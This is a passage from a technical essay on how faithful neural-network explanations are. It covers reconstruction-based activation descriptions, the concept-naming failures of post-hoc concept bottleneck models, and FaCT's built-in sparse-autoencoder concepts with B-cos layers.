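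2. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
3. A description can make the two close by identifying the activation, whether or not what it claims about the role is true.

A good score therefore doesn't show that the claim about the role is true. Deleting that claim might leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

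The first premise is a definition, close to that of Jacovi and Goldberg, and the second describes the score. The third needs evidence. The Anthropic researchers removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they removed true claims than false ones, and among false claims, it rose more for those related to the text than for unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the text would produce this pattern. If the score measured truth, there would be no reason for false claims to matter more when they are on topic. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, whereas an objective that strongly rewarded accuracy should have reduced it.

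However, the researchers removed only claims about the input text. Nobody has measured whether true claims about an activation's role improve the score more than false ones do. If they did, a high score would be evidence for the claim, though weak. The argument shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but it could still be some evidence of one.

Another objection is that words in the descriptions do affect behaviour. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the resulting difference between activations to steer the model, it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but argue that only the intervention showed that the activation affected the rhyme. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for any word that led to the same activation.

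The argument applies to concept dictionaries with one important change, because the substitution test does check something about the activation's role. It compares outputs to see whether the whole reconstruction has the same effect on the head as the original. With a linear head, readers can also calculate each concept's contribution from its score and direction, whereas they would have to take an explanation in English on trust. But the calculation uses only numbers, so if someone names a direction "blade" and claims that the network recognises chain saws by their blades, the test checks neither the name nor the claim.

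Šekrst and Geld propose that a check should be independent, meaning that the explanation could not have adapted to it during training. By this standard, a low KL divergence is weaker evidence for FACE than for CRAFT, because FACE minimises it directly. Deletion is more independent, since neither method trains on it. Šekrst and Geld also want researchers to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and to mark the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. Concept explanations could easily do this by listing each direction's measured contribution in one column and its proposed name in another.

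### Names and example images

The clearest evidence on whether concept names are accurate comes from concept bottleneck models, a related kind of model that first scores an image for named concepts, such as "striped" or "yellow belly", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The post-hoc version adds this step to a trained, frozen encoder. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) asked whether good classification shows that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

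The first experiment replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

Under simple conditions, they can also show why. Suppose all activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Bz, where the m columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1. Let the scores be c = Pa for a random matrix P with at least m rows. A classifier trained on the scores can then recover the activation exactly,

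a = B(PB)⁺c

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, and apply the original head to it. The number of random concepts needed depends on m and not on the full length of the activation. If ResNet50's 2,048-number activations lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random concepts would be enough.

A second experiment used 36 classes of artificial images showing shapes with known colours, textures and outlines. The team trained concept detectors in several ways and measured their accuracy. They then compared two classifiers that used the detectors' scores. One learned its own rule, while the other applied the correct rule, such as assigning a red striped square to the class of red striped squares.

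| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The last three rows use labels generated by image models. Every learned rule was almost perfect, even the one that used detectors on which the correct rule did little better than guessing. A learned rule can compensate for misnamed detectors. If the "red" detector responds to squares and the "square" detector responds to red, the classifier can use each score in place of the other.

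Grounding DINO detects objects that match a text description, and it rarely found these concepts. The authors suggest that it was trained on natural photographs and performed poorly on shapes on a white background, so its result is probably an extreme case. Its concept accuracy could still be 0.85 because a detector that never reports a concept is right whenever the concept is absent.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but errors that depend on the image content don't average out. For example, if a labelling model reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the detector learns to respond to water.

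Unlike these models, CRAFT and FACE keep the original head and find directions before anyone names them. Because the head is frozen, it can't learn to compensate for a faulty reconstruction. However, the substitution test is even less sensitive to the names than the learned classifiers' accuracy is, because the test, like the deletion score, never uses the names.

Example images aren't enough to establish that a "blade" concept detects blades, because they are usually the images that score highest on it, and a blade, the hand holding it and the sawdust may all appear together in them. Human agreement isn't enough either. In the ICE study, PCA preserved predictions best, but people found its concepts hardest to match and were just as confident about them as about the others. A direct test would be to label blades in new images and measure whether the "blade" score rises when a blade is present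 and stays low for hands and sawdust alone.

Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a simpler warning sign for cases without such labels. They trained a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the images in the task. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the worse the concept detectors performed on the task, with a correlation above 0.9. The check could also help when people name concepts using one collection of photos and apply the explanation to another, but it can't show that the original names were right.

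### Building the concepts into the network

A different response is to make the network compute its predictions from the concepts, so that the explanation and the model can't diverge. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The classifier then passes the substitution test automatically, because its later layers never receive the original activation.

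ICE's reconstructed model follows the same idea, but FaCT also changes the other layers. It uses B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on the input. With a weight vector ŵ of length 1, a single unit computes

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|ᴮ⁻¹

For a given image, a stack of such layers reduces to a single matrix multiplication. Each logit is therefore an exact sum of concept contributions, even if the concepts come from an early layer. The autoencoder's first step has no bias terms either, so each concept score is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

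All classes share one dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which 8 to 32 are active at each position. The shared dictionary helps to explain confusions between classes. For a basketball photo that the network labelled "volleyball", Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while other concepts contributed to only one.

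FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% lower than that of the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. A greater drawback is that FaCT can't explain an ordinary ResNet50 already in use. The user would have to replace that network with a new one, and the explanation would apply only to the new one.

Exact sums also don't show how the output would change if a concept were removed. For example, suppose a B-cos unit has ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, its input is (3, 4), and each channel is treated as a concept. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it from the first channel. Removing the second channel still raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. A concept that contributes zero can therefore affect the result, because it changes the weights applied to the others.

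The contributions ranked concepts well, since deleting concepts in order of contribution reduced the logit and the overall accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by Sobol indices or gradients. At one earlier layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse, and the team traced this to a small group of concepts that contributed to every decision. When the team protected this group from deletion, the contribution ranking still did better than the other two.

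FaCT doesn't remove the ambiguity between dictionaries. Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction would produce the same logits but could divide them among different concepts, and in each case the concepts' contributions would add up exactly to the logits.

Checking that predictions are preserved also doesn't test the concepts' names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the concepts' interpretability on a five-point scale. FaCT's concepts scored well above the network's individual channels, and showing the relevant pixels helped most with hard-to-read concepts from early layers. But the volunteers rated how clear a concept seemed, and the ICE participants' misplaced confidence suggests caution about such ratings.

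The team named the concepts using CLIP-Dissect, which looks for the text label whose pattern of responses in CLIP best matches the concept's. For the basketball photo, they chose the best of three suggestions for each concept. The resulting labels included "balls" and "jerseys", but also "rugby" for what they had described as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for limbs. Changing these names would not change the concepts' contributions to the two logits.
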